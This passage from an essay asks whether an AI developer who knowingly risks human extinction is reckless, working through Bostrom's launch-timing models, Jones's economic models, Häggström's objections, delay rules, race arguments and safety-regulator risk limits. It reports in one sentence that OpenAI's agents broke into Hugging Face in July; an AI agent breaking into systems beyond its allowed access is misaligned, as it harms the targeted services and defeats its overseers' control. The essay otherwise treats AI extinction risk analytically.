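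If the developer really has no figure in mind, a test based on the actor's own estimate is harder to apply. Simons observes that even people who set out to hurt someone often form no specific belief about the risk, and have at most a vague idea that they will probably succeed. Jurors would have to infer from what the developer did and said how seriously he took the danger, or ask him Glanville Williams's question of whether he would press the button if it endangered only his own children. Oberdiek's test would let them use a reasonable estimate of the size of the risk, if the developer was aware of the risk. A prosecutor would find that much easier, although reasonable estimates of the probability of extinction from AI currently differ by a factor of at least ten.

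"Nobody knows the probability" is a fairly good defense under structure A, because a prosecutor may be unable to prove that the developer believed the chance was as high as 5 percent. It is a poor defense under structure C. Unless the developer means that the danger is no more real to him than the bomb behind the remote control, he has admitted that he knew of a risk and could not say it was small, so the jurors can move directly to considering his reasons for taking it.

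## Can very large benefits outweigh a chance of extinction?

Someone who knowingly risks killing everyone needs an extremely good reason. AI developers' best reason is that superintelligence might save the people it endangers from dying of other causes. Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that this could make even a very high chance of extinction worth accepting, at least if we consider only the interests of people now alive.

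Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must choose between bypass surgery that might kill him today and a small daily risk of death that keeps adding up. He makes the comparison because disease, aging and other causes kill about 170,000 people a day. He answers the warning that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence by pointing out that everyone will also die if nobody does.

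If that is right, the comparison with Russian roulette is misleading in two ways. The heart patient is in danger with or without the operation, whereas the man facing the revolver would be safe if the player put it down. The patient is also the one who benefits if the operation succeeds, while the man gains nothing by surviving the game.

### Forty years or 1,400

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without a launch, the average person has about 40 years left, roughly global life expectancy minus the median age. If a launch fails, everyone dies immediately. If it succeeds, new medicine keeps everyone's annual risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent. At that constant rate, people live about another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

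Let *p* be the chance that it fails. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40

which means that *p* must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. At exactly 97 percent, the average person could expect 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 more years, slightly more than the 40 he has now.

The general version allows for life after the launch to be better as well as longer. Let *m*₀ and *m*₁ be the annual death rates without superintelligence and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400), and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the value of a year of life in each case. Launching is then worthwhile if

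*p* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

If each year of life became twice as good, the limit would rise from 97.1 to 98.6 percent. Quality matters more when the gain in years is smaller. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the limit would be 33 percent with no change in quality and 67 percent if life became twice as good. So the argument doesn't depend on anyone living for a thousand years.

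Bostrom considers 1,400 years conservative because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and suicides, or let people copy their minds onto computers. He makes his full case for the size of the benefits in this first model, then models how long it would be worth waiting for safer systems.

### If the longer lives never come

The model assumes that a system that doesn't kill everyone will certainly stop people from aging. But aging could be harder to treat than Bostrom expects, or a safe system might not be capable enough to stop it.

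Let *r* be the chance that a safe launch brings 1,400-year lives, and suppose that otherwise people keep their 40 years. After a safe launch, the average person can expect 1,400 × *r* + 40 × (1 − *r*) years, which simplifies to 40 + 1,360*r*. Launching is then worthwhile if

*p* < 1 − 40 / (40 + 1,360*r*)

If the chance of longevity is 10 percent, a safe launch is worth 176 years and the limit on *p* falls to 77 percent. If that chance is 1 percent, the limit is 25 percent.

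The calculations so far give the thousandth extra year of life the same value as the first. Bostrom doubts that most people value years this way, since few would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining years if they won and killed them if they lost. One of his later models uses a formula from health economics in which the value of a remaining life is proportional to its length raised to the power 0.74. Under this formula, someone with 40 years left would refuse a coin toss between death and 80 years but accept one between death and 102 years, which still seems like a lot of risk to take.

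People may also value a year of life less simply because it is further in the future. At Bostrom's middle discount rate of 3 percent, a year of life 50 years from now counts for less than a quarter as much as a year today. At that rate, the 40 years count as about 18, and the 1,400 as about 33.

The table gives the highest chance of extinction at which launching would still be worthwhile for the average person. The top row uses Bostrom's assumptions, and the other rows add the uncertainty about longevity.

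| Chance that a safe launch brings 1,400-year lives | All years count equally | Extra years count for less | Later years discounted at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97% | 93% | 44% |
| 10% | 77% | 56% | 7% |
| 1% | 25% | 11% | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 1.3% | 0.08% |

Bostrom's argument can hold even if the benefits are speculative. If all years count equally, a 1 percent chance of extinction is worth taking unless the chance of longevity is below about one in 3,400. The revolver's one in six is worth taking if the chance of longevity is above 0.6 percent. Doubts about longevity matter much more when combined with discounting. At a 10 percent chance of longevity, discounting cuts the highest acceptable chance of extinction from 77 to 7 percent.

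Discounting distant years is hard to defend when other people would live them, because someone who dies in 2126 loses as much as someone who dies today. A better reason for giving those years less weight is that people might get less out of them. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, dying before about seventy is a misfortune, but living far beyond seventy adds little. A much longer life would then be worth very little to anyone who would reach seventy anyway.

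Bostrom rejects this view. He thinks people are unenthusiastic about extreme old age because they associate it with pain, loneliness and declining abilities, which the new medicine would remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that people in their eighties want to live out the year, but it is little evidence of how much they would value a year of life at age 900. Most of the 1,400 years would be lived at ages far beyond any that people reach now.

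The average also doesn't show who gains. Suppose a safe launch were certain to bring 1,400-year lives, but only to the richest tenth of the population. The average gain would be the same as with a 10 percent chance of longevity for everyone. The formula would therefore again allow a 77 percent chance of extinction, even though nine in ten people would face that danger and gain nothing.

Even if everyone had the same chance of benefiting, some people would have more to lose than others. If the chance of longevity is 1 percent and all years count equally, a patient with six months left should accept up to a 97 percent chance of dying in the launch, while a healthy 20-year-old with 60 years left should accept only up to 18 percent. A surgeon can operate on just the patient, but whoever launches a superintelligence chooses for both people. Bostrom accepts that old, sick or poor people have more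 reason to hurry than comfortable people, and he notes that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off would favor an earlier launch.

### How much risk is wealth worth?

Bostrom's argument depends almost entirely on longer lives. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Jones considers how much risk people should take to become richer. Jones supposes that advanced AI would make income grow by 10 percent a year, five times the usual American rate, but would also carry a 1 percent chance of extinction in each year of use.

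As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them, and they have more to lose by dying. At some point they should switch the AI off. In Jones's model, they should use it as long as

*v* < *g* / *δ*

where *g* is the growth rate, *δ* is the annual chance of extinction, and *v* is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. For the average American, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and consumption is about $40,000, so *v* is about 6. With 10 percent growth and a 1 percent risk, *g*/*δ* is 10, so people should keep using the AI until *v* has risen from 6 to 10.

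How long that takes depends on how quickly extra income loses its value, which economists call the curvature of utility and measure with γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, and *v* rises slowly. People should then use the AI for 40 years, which makes them 55 times richer but carries a total extinction risk of 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three.

If γ is 2, well-being in Jones's units equals 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption relative to today's level. The average American is already at 6 and could never reach 7, however rich they became. People should then use the AI for only four and a half years, becoming 57 percent richer and accepting a total risk of 4 percent. If γ is 3, they should accept a total risk of 2 percent.

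These results are also very sensitive to the annual risk. With γ at 1, if the risk is 2 percent instead of 1, *g*/*δ* is 5, which is below 6, and the average American should not use the AI at all, rather than use it for forty years. Jones says he made up both figures, and nobody knows how to measure the difference between them.

Poorer people should be more willing to accept the risk. With γ at 2 and an annual risk of 2 percent, anyone who consumes less than about 86 percent of the American average, which includes most of the world's population, would still gain from using the AI for a while. An American developer who rejected the technology because life is already good would be relying on a premise that isn't true for most of the people affected.

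Jones's second model is closer to Bostrom's, because all the danger comes at once, when people adopt the technology. Without it, income grows at 2 percent a year and people live for 100 years on average. With it, income either grows at 10 percent a year or immediately becomes infinite. Jones also considers the case where AI halves the death rate, so that people live for 200 years on average. The table gives the highest one-time risk of extinction worth taking in each case.

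| γ | 10% growth, same lifespan | 10% growth, doubled lifespan | Infinite income, same lifespan | Infinite income, doubled lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With γ at 2, even infinite wealth would justify at most a 7 percent risk of extinction. It would raise well-being from 6 to its ceiling of 7. If people would otherwise stay at 6 forever, that gain would justify a risk of up to one in seven, or 14 percent. But ordinary growth would eventually take them most of the way to the ceiling, and after discounting, that growth provides half of the total gain. The AI adds only the other half, so the justifiable risk falls to 7 percent.

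Doubling lifespans has a much larger effect because it doesn't run into this ceiling. Extinction takes away years of life and longer lives add them, so Jones describes the two as "in the same units". If γ is 2 or 3, whether a 20 percent risk is worth taking depends almost entirely on whether AI extends lives, and hardly at all on how rich it makes people. But the effect is large only if longer lives are likely. With γ at 2 and 10 percent growth, a 10 percent chance that AI doubles lifespans raises the limit on acceptable risk only from 4.9 to about 8 percent.

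If γ is exactly 1, any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite income. Jones finds this unappealing and points out that economists generally use higher values of γ. It is reasonable to prefer the lower rows of the table for these reasons, although doing so means choosing γ partly by whether its results seem acceptable.

Jones also assumes that a 10 percent chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. He acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, which would lower all these limits. Unlike Bostrom, he includes people born later, but counting them doesn't always favor caution. With γ at 2 and infinite income, discounting the future less lowers the limit from 7 to 3 percent if lifespans stay the same, but raises it from 30 to 91 percent if they double, because the future population is larger and also lives longer.

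Even when a risk is worth taking, it can be worth spending money to reduce it. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates that Americans would pay about $100,000 each to avoid a 1 percent chance of death, which is more than a year's output per person. He finds that spending at least 1 percent of national output a year on reducing the risk from AI is justified in most scenarios, even if we give no weight to later generations. So a developer may still be reckless after showing that the benefits outweigh the danger, if he could have made the system much safer at a reasonable price.

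### What the patient wants

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom measures the length and quality of people's lives but leaves out most of their actual preferences. He expects that if you asked an average person what chance of dying in an AI apocalypse they would accept in exchange for a life of 1,000 years, they would find the question crazy rather than answer 95 percent, or even 1 percent.

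Bostrom anticipates part of this objection. He notes that people's stated preferences may differ from their interests, because people can misjudge how dangerous AI is or how good life would be afterwards, or may just say what sounds respectable. Häggström replies that overriding people's preferences on these grounds is paternalism. He doesn't oppose all paternalism, but he opposes using it to justify a 95 percent risk of killing everyone for the chance of very long lives.

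Häggström's prediction about the average person is a guess, but a plausible one, given how many shoppers in the insecticide study refused a small new risk. People might answer differently if the question began with the fact that they will die anyway, and it isn't clear that either answer would be their real preference.

People also care about what happens to others. Bostrom thinks these concerns roughly cancel out, because grandparents may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake, while the young may want to hurry for their parents' sake. But he considers only feelings about people alive now. Häggström and many other people care about future generations. Even someone who thinks only existing people matter could therefore count extinction as an additional loss, because it would prevent something existing people want.

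The surgery comparison makes the omission of consent more noticeable, because surgeons may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if the operation would greatly extend his life. A commenter on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* similarly argued that Bostrom's analysis lets a social planner decide when to operate and leaves out the patient's preferences. Häggström adds that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström himself would require the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population.

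His other main complaint is that Bostrom leaves out future people. This is surprising because Bostrom's earlier work helped to found longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in our decisions. Bostrom states that he is adopting a person-affecting view for the paper and leaving the impersonal view for later work, and he writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions".

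Häggström calls the restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause". He thinks it lets Bostrom publish an argument for rushing ahead and, if anyone objects, say that he was only working out what one view implies. Häggström thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing which analysis to publish first, given that a superintelligence might kill everyone before he finishes the second. In a note at the top of the forum version, Bostrom warns that other important factors would affect the best timing overall and says that the impersonal analysis "might never get done".

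Bostrom can reasonably examine one part of a moral question at a time, and his paper is useful even to people who reject its starting point. If launching superintelligence would shorten the lives of people now alive, hardly anyone would have a reason to want it. But even if it would lengthen their lives, the loss to everyone else could still make it wrong, so the model can rule out a launch more easily than it can justify one. Bostrom's sentence comparing superintelligence to risky surgery rather than Russian roulette omits this qualification, and a developer seeking to defend a launch would probably quote it alone.

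### The benefit a developer may claim

In a prosecution for recklessness, Bostrom's argument would matter most under structure C, the pure balancing test. On his simplest figures, if a launch has a probability *p* of causing extinction, the average person loses 40 × *p* expected years and gains 1,360 × (1 − *p*). The loss exceeds the gain only if *p* is above 97 percent. Because the Model Penal Code also requires a gross deviation, the loss would have to be much larger than the gain. If that means at least twice as large, a developer who was 98 percent sure that his system would kill everyone would not be reckless.

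Structures A and B give the same result, because a 98 percent chance of extinction is far above their minimums. A minimum can excuse a developer whose risk is small, but it doesn't prevent a large claimed benefit from excusing a huge risk.

Jurors might doubt the benefit and think a safe system has only a one-in-1,000 chance of bringing 1,400-year lives. If all years count equally, the limit then falls to 3 percent. But the developer can reply that people who copied their minds onto computers might live for 40,040 years, which brings the limit back up to 50 percent. A lifespan of a million years would raise it to 96 percent. This is Pascal's mugging again, except that one in 1,000 is ten times Buffon's cutoff, so no plausible rule about ignoring tiny probabilities would exclude it.

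The verdict therefore depends on how strictly jurors examine the benefits the developer claims. A surgeon can point to earlier patients who survived the operation, but a developer who promises an end to aging has no earlier patients. His estimate of the benefit is a subjective probability, like his critics' estimates of the risk. Jurors should hold both to the same standard, so he can't dismiss a 10 percent chance of extinction as guesswork while relying on a 10 percent chance that people will live 1,400 years.

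A strict jury might count only benefits similar to what medicine has already achieved. Suppose, for illustration, the developer shows that his system has a 30 percent chance of curing the major cancers, and that the cure would add three years to the average life. A safe launch would then add an expected 0.9 years to the average person's remaining 40, and the highest risk worth taking would be 1 − 40/40.9, or about 2 percent.

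On these figures, a 1 percent chance of extinction is still worth taking for people now alive, so being strict about benefits doesn't make every developer's risk unjustifiable. It does rule out the larger risks that some AI researchers expect. At 10 percent, the average person would lose four expected years of life and gain less than ten months. Even that gain would not count in the developer's favor if people could get the same cure from a safer system.

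## What should taking the risk now be compared with?

A risk is justified by its advantage over the best safer alternative. A surgeon may perform an operation that kills three patients in four if the patient will otherwise die. But if a drug saves 60 percent of patients with the same disease, operating instead lowers the patient's chance of survival from 60 to 25 percent, so the operation has no advantage to justify its risk.

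Jurors have to judge the surgeon by the circumstances he knew about, so if he had never heard of the drug, he would be negligent at most.

The same test lowers the risk that an AI developer may take. Suppose his system would add an expected 0.9 years to the average person's remaining 40 by curing cancers. If nothing else would produce the cure, a risk of up to about 2 percent is worth taking. But if safer tools would provide 0.6 of those years anyway, people can already expect 40.6 years, and the highest risk worth taking is 1 − 40.6/40.9, or about 0.7 percent.

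### Now, later or never

Bostrom's limit of 97 percent comes from comparing a launch now with never launching. Yudkowsky, in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, calls "now or never" a false dichotomy. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote a book together on extinction from AI, think it would be a great tragedy if humanity never built smarter-than-human minds, but they want people to take the time to build them properly. Meanwhile, they would speed up gene therapy, cancer vaccines and narrow AI tools for medical research. They also recommend preserving the brains of people who die, so that later medicine might revive them.

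They think these methods give the sick better odds than superintelligence does, because they expect a superintelligence built soon to kill everyone, including the sick. Someone who puts that risk at 10 percent can't rely on their conclusion. A patient with a year to live might reasonably prefer a 90 percent chance of surviving the launch to waiting for slow medical research or having their brain preserved, since nobody has yet revived a preserved brain. But the patient could also ask whether the risk would be lower in six months, just as the heart patient in Bostrom's comparison might wait for a more skillful surgeon. Bostrom's models allow for the risk to fall during a delay.

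### The waiting rule

Waiting a year is worthwhile for people now alive if it makes them more likely to survive until a successful launch. Let *p*₁ be the chance that a launch today kills everyone, *p*₂ the chance if the launch happens a year from now, and *m* the share of people who die of other causes in between. The average person survives a launch today with probability 1 − *p*₁. If the launch comes a year later, he has to survive the year and then the launch, so waiting is better if

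(1 − *m*)(1 − *p*₂) > 1 − *p*₁

which rearranges to

*p*₁ − *p*₂ > *m* × (1 − *p*₂)

The left side is how much a year's delay reduces the risk of catastrophe. The right side is the share of people who die that year, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds, because people who die waiting lose only what a successful launch would have given them. Delay is the precaution here, and as in the Hand formula, its benefit has to outweigh its burden.

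Suppose the risk is 10 percent today and falls by 30 percent of its value each year. The table compares, in percentage points, each year's fall with the loss from waiting at two death rates.

| Year of waiting | Risk at start and end | Fall in risk | Cost if 2.5% die each year | Cost if 0.76% die each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% to 7% | 3.0 | 2.3 | 0.70 |
| Second | 7% to 4.9% | 2.1 | 2.4 | 0.72 |
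| Third | 4.9% to 3.4% | 1.5 | 2.4 | 0.73 |
| Fourth | 3.4% to 2.4% | 1.0 | 2.4 | 0.74 |
| Fifth | 2.4% to 1.7% | 0.72 | 2.5 | 0.74 |

At the higher death rate, people should wait one year, which raises the average person's chance of surviving the launch from 90 to 90.7 percent. At the lower rate they should wait four years, and the chance rises to 94.7 percent. Bostrom's formula, which allows for fractions of a year and counts the time people live while they wait, gives waits of 1.3 and 4.7 years.

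The rule counts everyone who dies during the wait as someone a successful launch would have saved. If a safe system has only a 1 percent chance of bringing 1,400-year lives, waiting does less harm, and the best delay at the lower death rate grows from four years to about eight.

### Which death rate?

The 2.5 percent comes from the appendix to Bostrom's paper, where it is 1 divided by the 40 years the average person has left. The 0.76 percent is the share of people who actually die each year. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, out of 8.2 billion people.

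Neither death rate holds throughout the lives of people now alive. At a constant 0.76 percent, they would have 132 years left on average, so the rate must rise as they age. A constant 2.5 percent gives the right average remaining lifespan but puts far too many deaths in the next few years, which are the years that matter when deciding on a short delay. In the example, waiting a fourth year is still worthwhile as long as the death rate that year is below about 1.05 percent.

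The choice of rate makes a large difference to some of Bostrom's results. The middle column below shows his figures, and the last column shows the results of his formula at the lower rate.

| Risk today | Yearly fall in risk | Best delay at 2.5% | Best delay at 0.76% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Half | 7 months | 2.4 years |
| 20% | None | Launch now | Launch now |
| 20% | A tenth | 8 months | 11 years |
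| 20% | Half | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |
| 50% | A tenth | 9.4 years | 20 years |
| 50% | Nine-tenths | 1.7 years | 2.2 years |

The delays of 11 and 20 years are too long, because the death rate would rise over that time. But the shorter delays are more accurate at the lower rate. Even Bostrom's figures include several delays of more than a year, so a developer who cites his paper to defend an immediate launch has to show that the risk is low or isn't falling much.

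The yearly fall in risk is the hardest number to estimate. The risk falls only if people use the delay for research and precautions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland doubts that the risks could become that small in a year or two. The AI Futures Project, Lifland's AI forecasting group, thinks it would take many years of slower development.

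### When to wait

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence is built, before anyone deploys it widely. Until it exists, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which lessons will carry over. Afterwards, they can test the system itself and use its abilities to speed up their work. Progress slows again once the easiest problems are solved. In his model, the best policy is therefore often to pause for a few months or years once the system exists, and in some cases to move faster beforehand to reach that point sooner.

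In another version, nobody knows how dangerous the system is, and researchers test it each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 40 percent chance of causing a catastrophe fails such a test 40 percent of the time. The tests are too crude to distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one, but repeated failures strongly suggest a high risk. The best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and hold it back if it keeps failing, instead of fixing a date in advance.

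Bostrom's argument gives little support to a developer who has finished a system but refuses to spend a few months testing it. About 0.76 percent of the population dies each year, so about 0.19 percent would die during a three-month delay. If testing would lower a 10 percent risk of catastrophe by even half a percentage point, the delay is worthwhile.

### What delay can cost

The 62 million deaths in a year of waiting are a serious loss, and the waiting rule includes all of them. Nuclear war or an engineered disease could also kill everyone before a superintelligence was available to help prevent it. These dangers add to *m* in the rule. They would have to add about 0.3 percentage points to an annual death rate of 0.76 percent to shorten the best delay in the example from four years to three. Bostrom warns that AI just short of superintelligence could make the world more dangerous, for instance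 by helping people make biological weapons.

A badly run pause could fail to lower the risk at all. Bostrom lists many ways this might happen, including these:

- The pause might come too early, seem pointless, and make people less willing to pause later when it would help more.
- It might exempt the military and so move the work into secret programs.
- Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI advanced explosively once the pause ended.
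- A short pause might become a permanent ban, which would sacrifice the benefits altogether.

These are possibilities, and Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely they are. They matter because a launch should be compared with a delay that people could actually carry out. But a company that holds back its own system for three months avoids most of them. Bostrom considers this kind of pause relatively attractive, since it needs no new regulator and ends naturally when a competitor catches up.

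### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic has tried something similar. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model.) Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files that would let a thief run it, and said no incident had prompted the decision. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams working on model capabilities to safety projects.

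Amodei called the six-week pause in pretraining a "very substantial" delay because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, since Anthropic's other research continues, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company might have been due for a break between training runs anyway.

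The project expects more from another of Anthropic's measures, a 14-day wait before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. If Anthropic kept this up throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks.

If the delay postpones both dangerous capabilities and the cures by three days, at most about 510,000 more people die. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by about one in 16,000. A six-week delay would need to lower it by only about one in 1,150. Reductions this small are quite plausible if the engineers and the extra time improve security and alignment, so the best objection to the delay is that it is too short.

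### "Others will do it anyway"

The comparison so far assumes that nobody else will launch if the developer waits. Many people in the industry think this is false. According to Fudan University's summary, an Anthropic report concluded that a laboratory that paused alone would fall behind without achieving its safety aims. In the September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that not building AI either deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast "is reckless".

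If others would create the danger anyway, the developer should be judged by the risk he adds, which is the chance of extinction if he goes ahead minus the chance if he doesn't. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post supposed that things have about an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic builds superintelligence quickly and a 60 percent chance if a rival does. If one of them is certain to build it, Anthropic lowers the risk by 20 percentage points by going ahead. The table keeps the 20 percent risk for the first developer but changes what the rival does.

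| What the rival does | Risk if the first developer abstains | Risk if he launches | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly launches, but only if he abstains | 40% | 20% | 20 points lower |
| Has a 30% chance of launching, and only if he abstains | 12% | 20% | 8 points higher |
| Launches whatever he does | 40% | 52% | 12 points higher |
| Takes more care without the competition, cutting its own risk to 15% | 15% | 20% | 5 points higher |

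In the third row, people have to survive both launches, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 if the two are independent. The developer's own launch is as safe as in the first row, but it doesn't replace the more dangerous one. Similarly, a man who fires a revolver loaded with one round at someone's head can't defend himself by saying that a second man's revolver has two, unless firing first will stop the second man from shooting.

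The last row is close to an objection from the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that when Anthropic races to superintelligence, it induces others to race too. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, but thinks that Anthropic's example also leads other companies to adopt safer practices, and that the overall risk is lower than if Anthropic didn't exist. Both effects are plausible, but which is larger depends on how rivals would have behaved without Anthropic, which nobody can observe.

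Every company in a race can argue that its rivals would carry on without it. In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, dividing the same resources among more firms makes them spend more on speed and less on safety. If the market is large enough, the firms in the model race even though reaching their goal has a negative expected value. Suppose there are five firms and each is right that the other four would carry on. Each firm then adds little risk by continuing, but the five together create all of the risk, and an agreement among them to stop would remove it.

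Rivals may also be more willing to slow down than the argument assumes. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI paused its model training after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that companies may have to pace AI development. In June, Anthropic had suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported that the leading laboratories would have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that Anthropic's proposal was a genuine call to slow down.

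Before "others will do it anyway" can count as a justification, a developer should have to show several things:

- A rival would probably launch a comparable system, and about as soon, if he held back.
- The rival's launch would be more dangerous than his.
- Going ahead would prevent the rival's launch or make it safer, and would not merely add a second danger or hurry the rival along.
- He has seriously tried safer ways to restrain the rival, such as offering to slow down together under inspection.

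The second condition is hard to prove. A developer who says that nobody can estimate the risk from his own system can't rely on a confident estimate that his rival's is twice as dangerous. The fourth condition repeats the safer-alternative test. Lifland's group would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. It would have American companies resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as they could without losing.

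Even a developer who meets all four conditions is justified in moving only as fast as he must to stay ahead. If he has a six-month lead and could use three of those months to make the system safer, competition from the rival does not justify launching today.

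## Does it matter that everyone would die?

A system with a 1 percent chance of killing everyone has a 1 percent chance of killing any particular person. That would be a large risk to impose on somebody even if nobody else were in danger. If the chance is one in a million, each person's risk looks trivial, and the overall risk is serious only because of the number of people exposed to it.

### One person's risk

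Safety regulators limit how much danger a business may impose on one person. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, sets the upper limit at a one-in-10,000 chance of death a year for the public and one in 1,000 for workers. The regulator calls a risk below one in a million "broadly acceptable". Hazardous industries around the world generally use the same figures, according to Risktec, a safety consultancy. The Dutch limit is stricter, at one in a million a year for homes and schools near a dangerous plant, according to *Safety Standards*, part of a TU Delft engineering textbook.

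These limits are yearly, but the danger from launching an AI system might come all at once. One way to compare the two is to calculate how many years of exposure at each limit would add up to a 1 percent risk for one person.

| Yearly limit on one person's risk of death | Who it applies to | Years at the limit that add up to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | British workers | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | The British public | 100 |
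| 1 in a million | Dutch homes and schools near dangerous plants | 10,000 |

A launch with a 1 percent chance of extinction would expose each person at once to as much risk of death as a British factory is allowed to impose on a neighbor over a century. Even spread evenly over ten years, that risk would be ten times the yearly limit.

HSE generally treats a risk above its upper limit as unacceptable whatever the benefits. Between the two limits, people may tolerate a risk for its benefits, but the business must make it as low as is reasonably practicable. Unlike this British framework, Structures A and B have only a lower limit.

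The regulator calls its limits guidelines, allows for exceptional reasons, and accepts that emergency crews may have to exceed them to save lives. It also says that the limits rarely matter in practice, because even dangerous industries are well below them. In 1999–2000, for example, about one British construction worker in 21,000 died at work.

A launch with a 1 percent chance of killing everyone raises a young person's yearly risk of death by a much larger factor than average. HSE puts the ordinary risk at about one in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime, so a developer could argue that life is dangerous anyway and the launch adds roughly one normal year's danger. For a healthy 20-year-old, whose yearly risk is about 0.07 percent, it adds about 14 years' worth.

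The developer's better reply is that his system would make people safer overall. HSE makes a similar point about electricity, which kills some people every year but saves many more. If the system would lower each person's total risk, it would be odd to forbid the system because of a limit meant to protect that person. But the developer would have to show that it would lower everyone's total risk, and that no safer system could do the same.

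With a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, however, each person loses only minutes of expected life, as in one-in-a-million roulette. Each person's risk is also no greater than that from one year at the "broadly acceptable" level. If the risk is substantial, it must be because of how many people face it.

### Counting everyone

TU Delft gives the example of a car with a one-in-100,000 chance each year of killing somebody through a technical fault. An owner might well accept that risk. If the maker sells 1,000 cars, the fault kills someone about once a century. If it sells ten million, the fault kills about 100 people every year, although the risk from each car is the same.

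A one-in-a-million chance of extinction likewise amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Häggström points out that the figure becomes 10 billion if we replace the present population with 10^16, a conservative estimate of the number of people who might live on Earth in the future. For a 1 percent chance, the two figures are 80 million and 100 trillion.

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether those future people belong in the sum. On a person-affecting view, we count only effects on people who exist, or who will exist whatever we do. On an impersonal view, we also count the loss of people who would otherwise have existed.

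In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 percent of people, and a war that kills everyone. With today's population, the smaller war would kill 7.92 billion people and the larger one 80 million more. Parfit still thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because the survivors could have descendants. If there would be 10^16 descendants, we would lose over a million times as many lives by killing the last 1 percent of people as by killing the first 99 percent. If we count only people now alive, we would lose about a hundredth as many.

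Philosophers disagree partly about whether extinction is bad only because of how people die, or also because of what would be missing afterwards. Suppose everyone freely decides not to have children, and humanity dies out peacefully over 120 years. Philosophers who care only about how people die see nothing bad in this. Others think it would be a tragedy, because there would be no more happy lives, and nobody would finish the work of science or look at the paintings. A few philosophers think a world without people would be better, but nearly all of them condemn killing people to bring it about. It would therefore be terrible on almost any view for an AI to kill everyone, but philosophers disagree about how much worse this would be than eight billion ordinary deaths.

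Counting future people can easily reverse a verdict. In the earlier example, a system has a 30 percent chance of curing the major cancers and a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. The average person gains about six months of expected life, which is about 4 billion years across the population. If 10^16 future people would each live for 70 years, a 1 percent chance of losing them is an expected loss of 7 × 10^15 years. Even if we gave a future year a millionth of the weight of a present one, the loss would count as 7 billion years, which is more than the 4 billion gained, so the launch would no longer be worthwhile.

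An impersonal view can also favor a launch because, as Bostrom notes, advanced AI could protect humanity from other dangers. If a system had a 1 percent chance of causing extinction but lowered the chance of extinction from everything else by 2 percentage points, future people would gain from the launch, though they would gain even more from a safer launch a little later. If humanity has 100 million years ahead of it, delaying a better world by a year wastes only one hundred-millionth of that time, so the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the total chance of extinction by more than about one in 100 million. Under the earlier waiting rule, which counts only people now alive, the reduction has to be about 0.7 percentage points.

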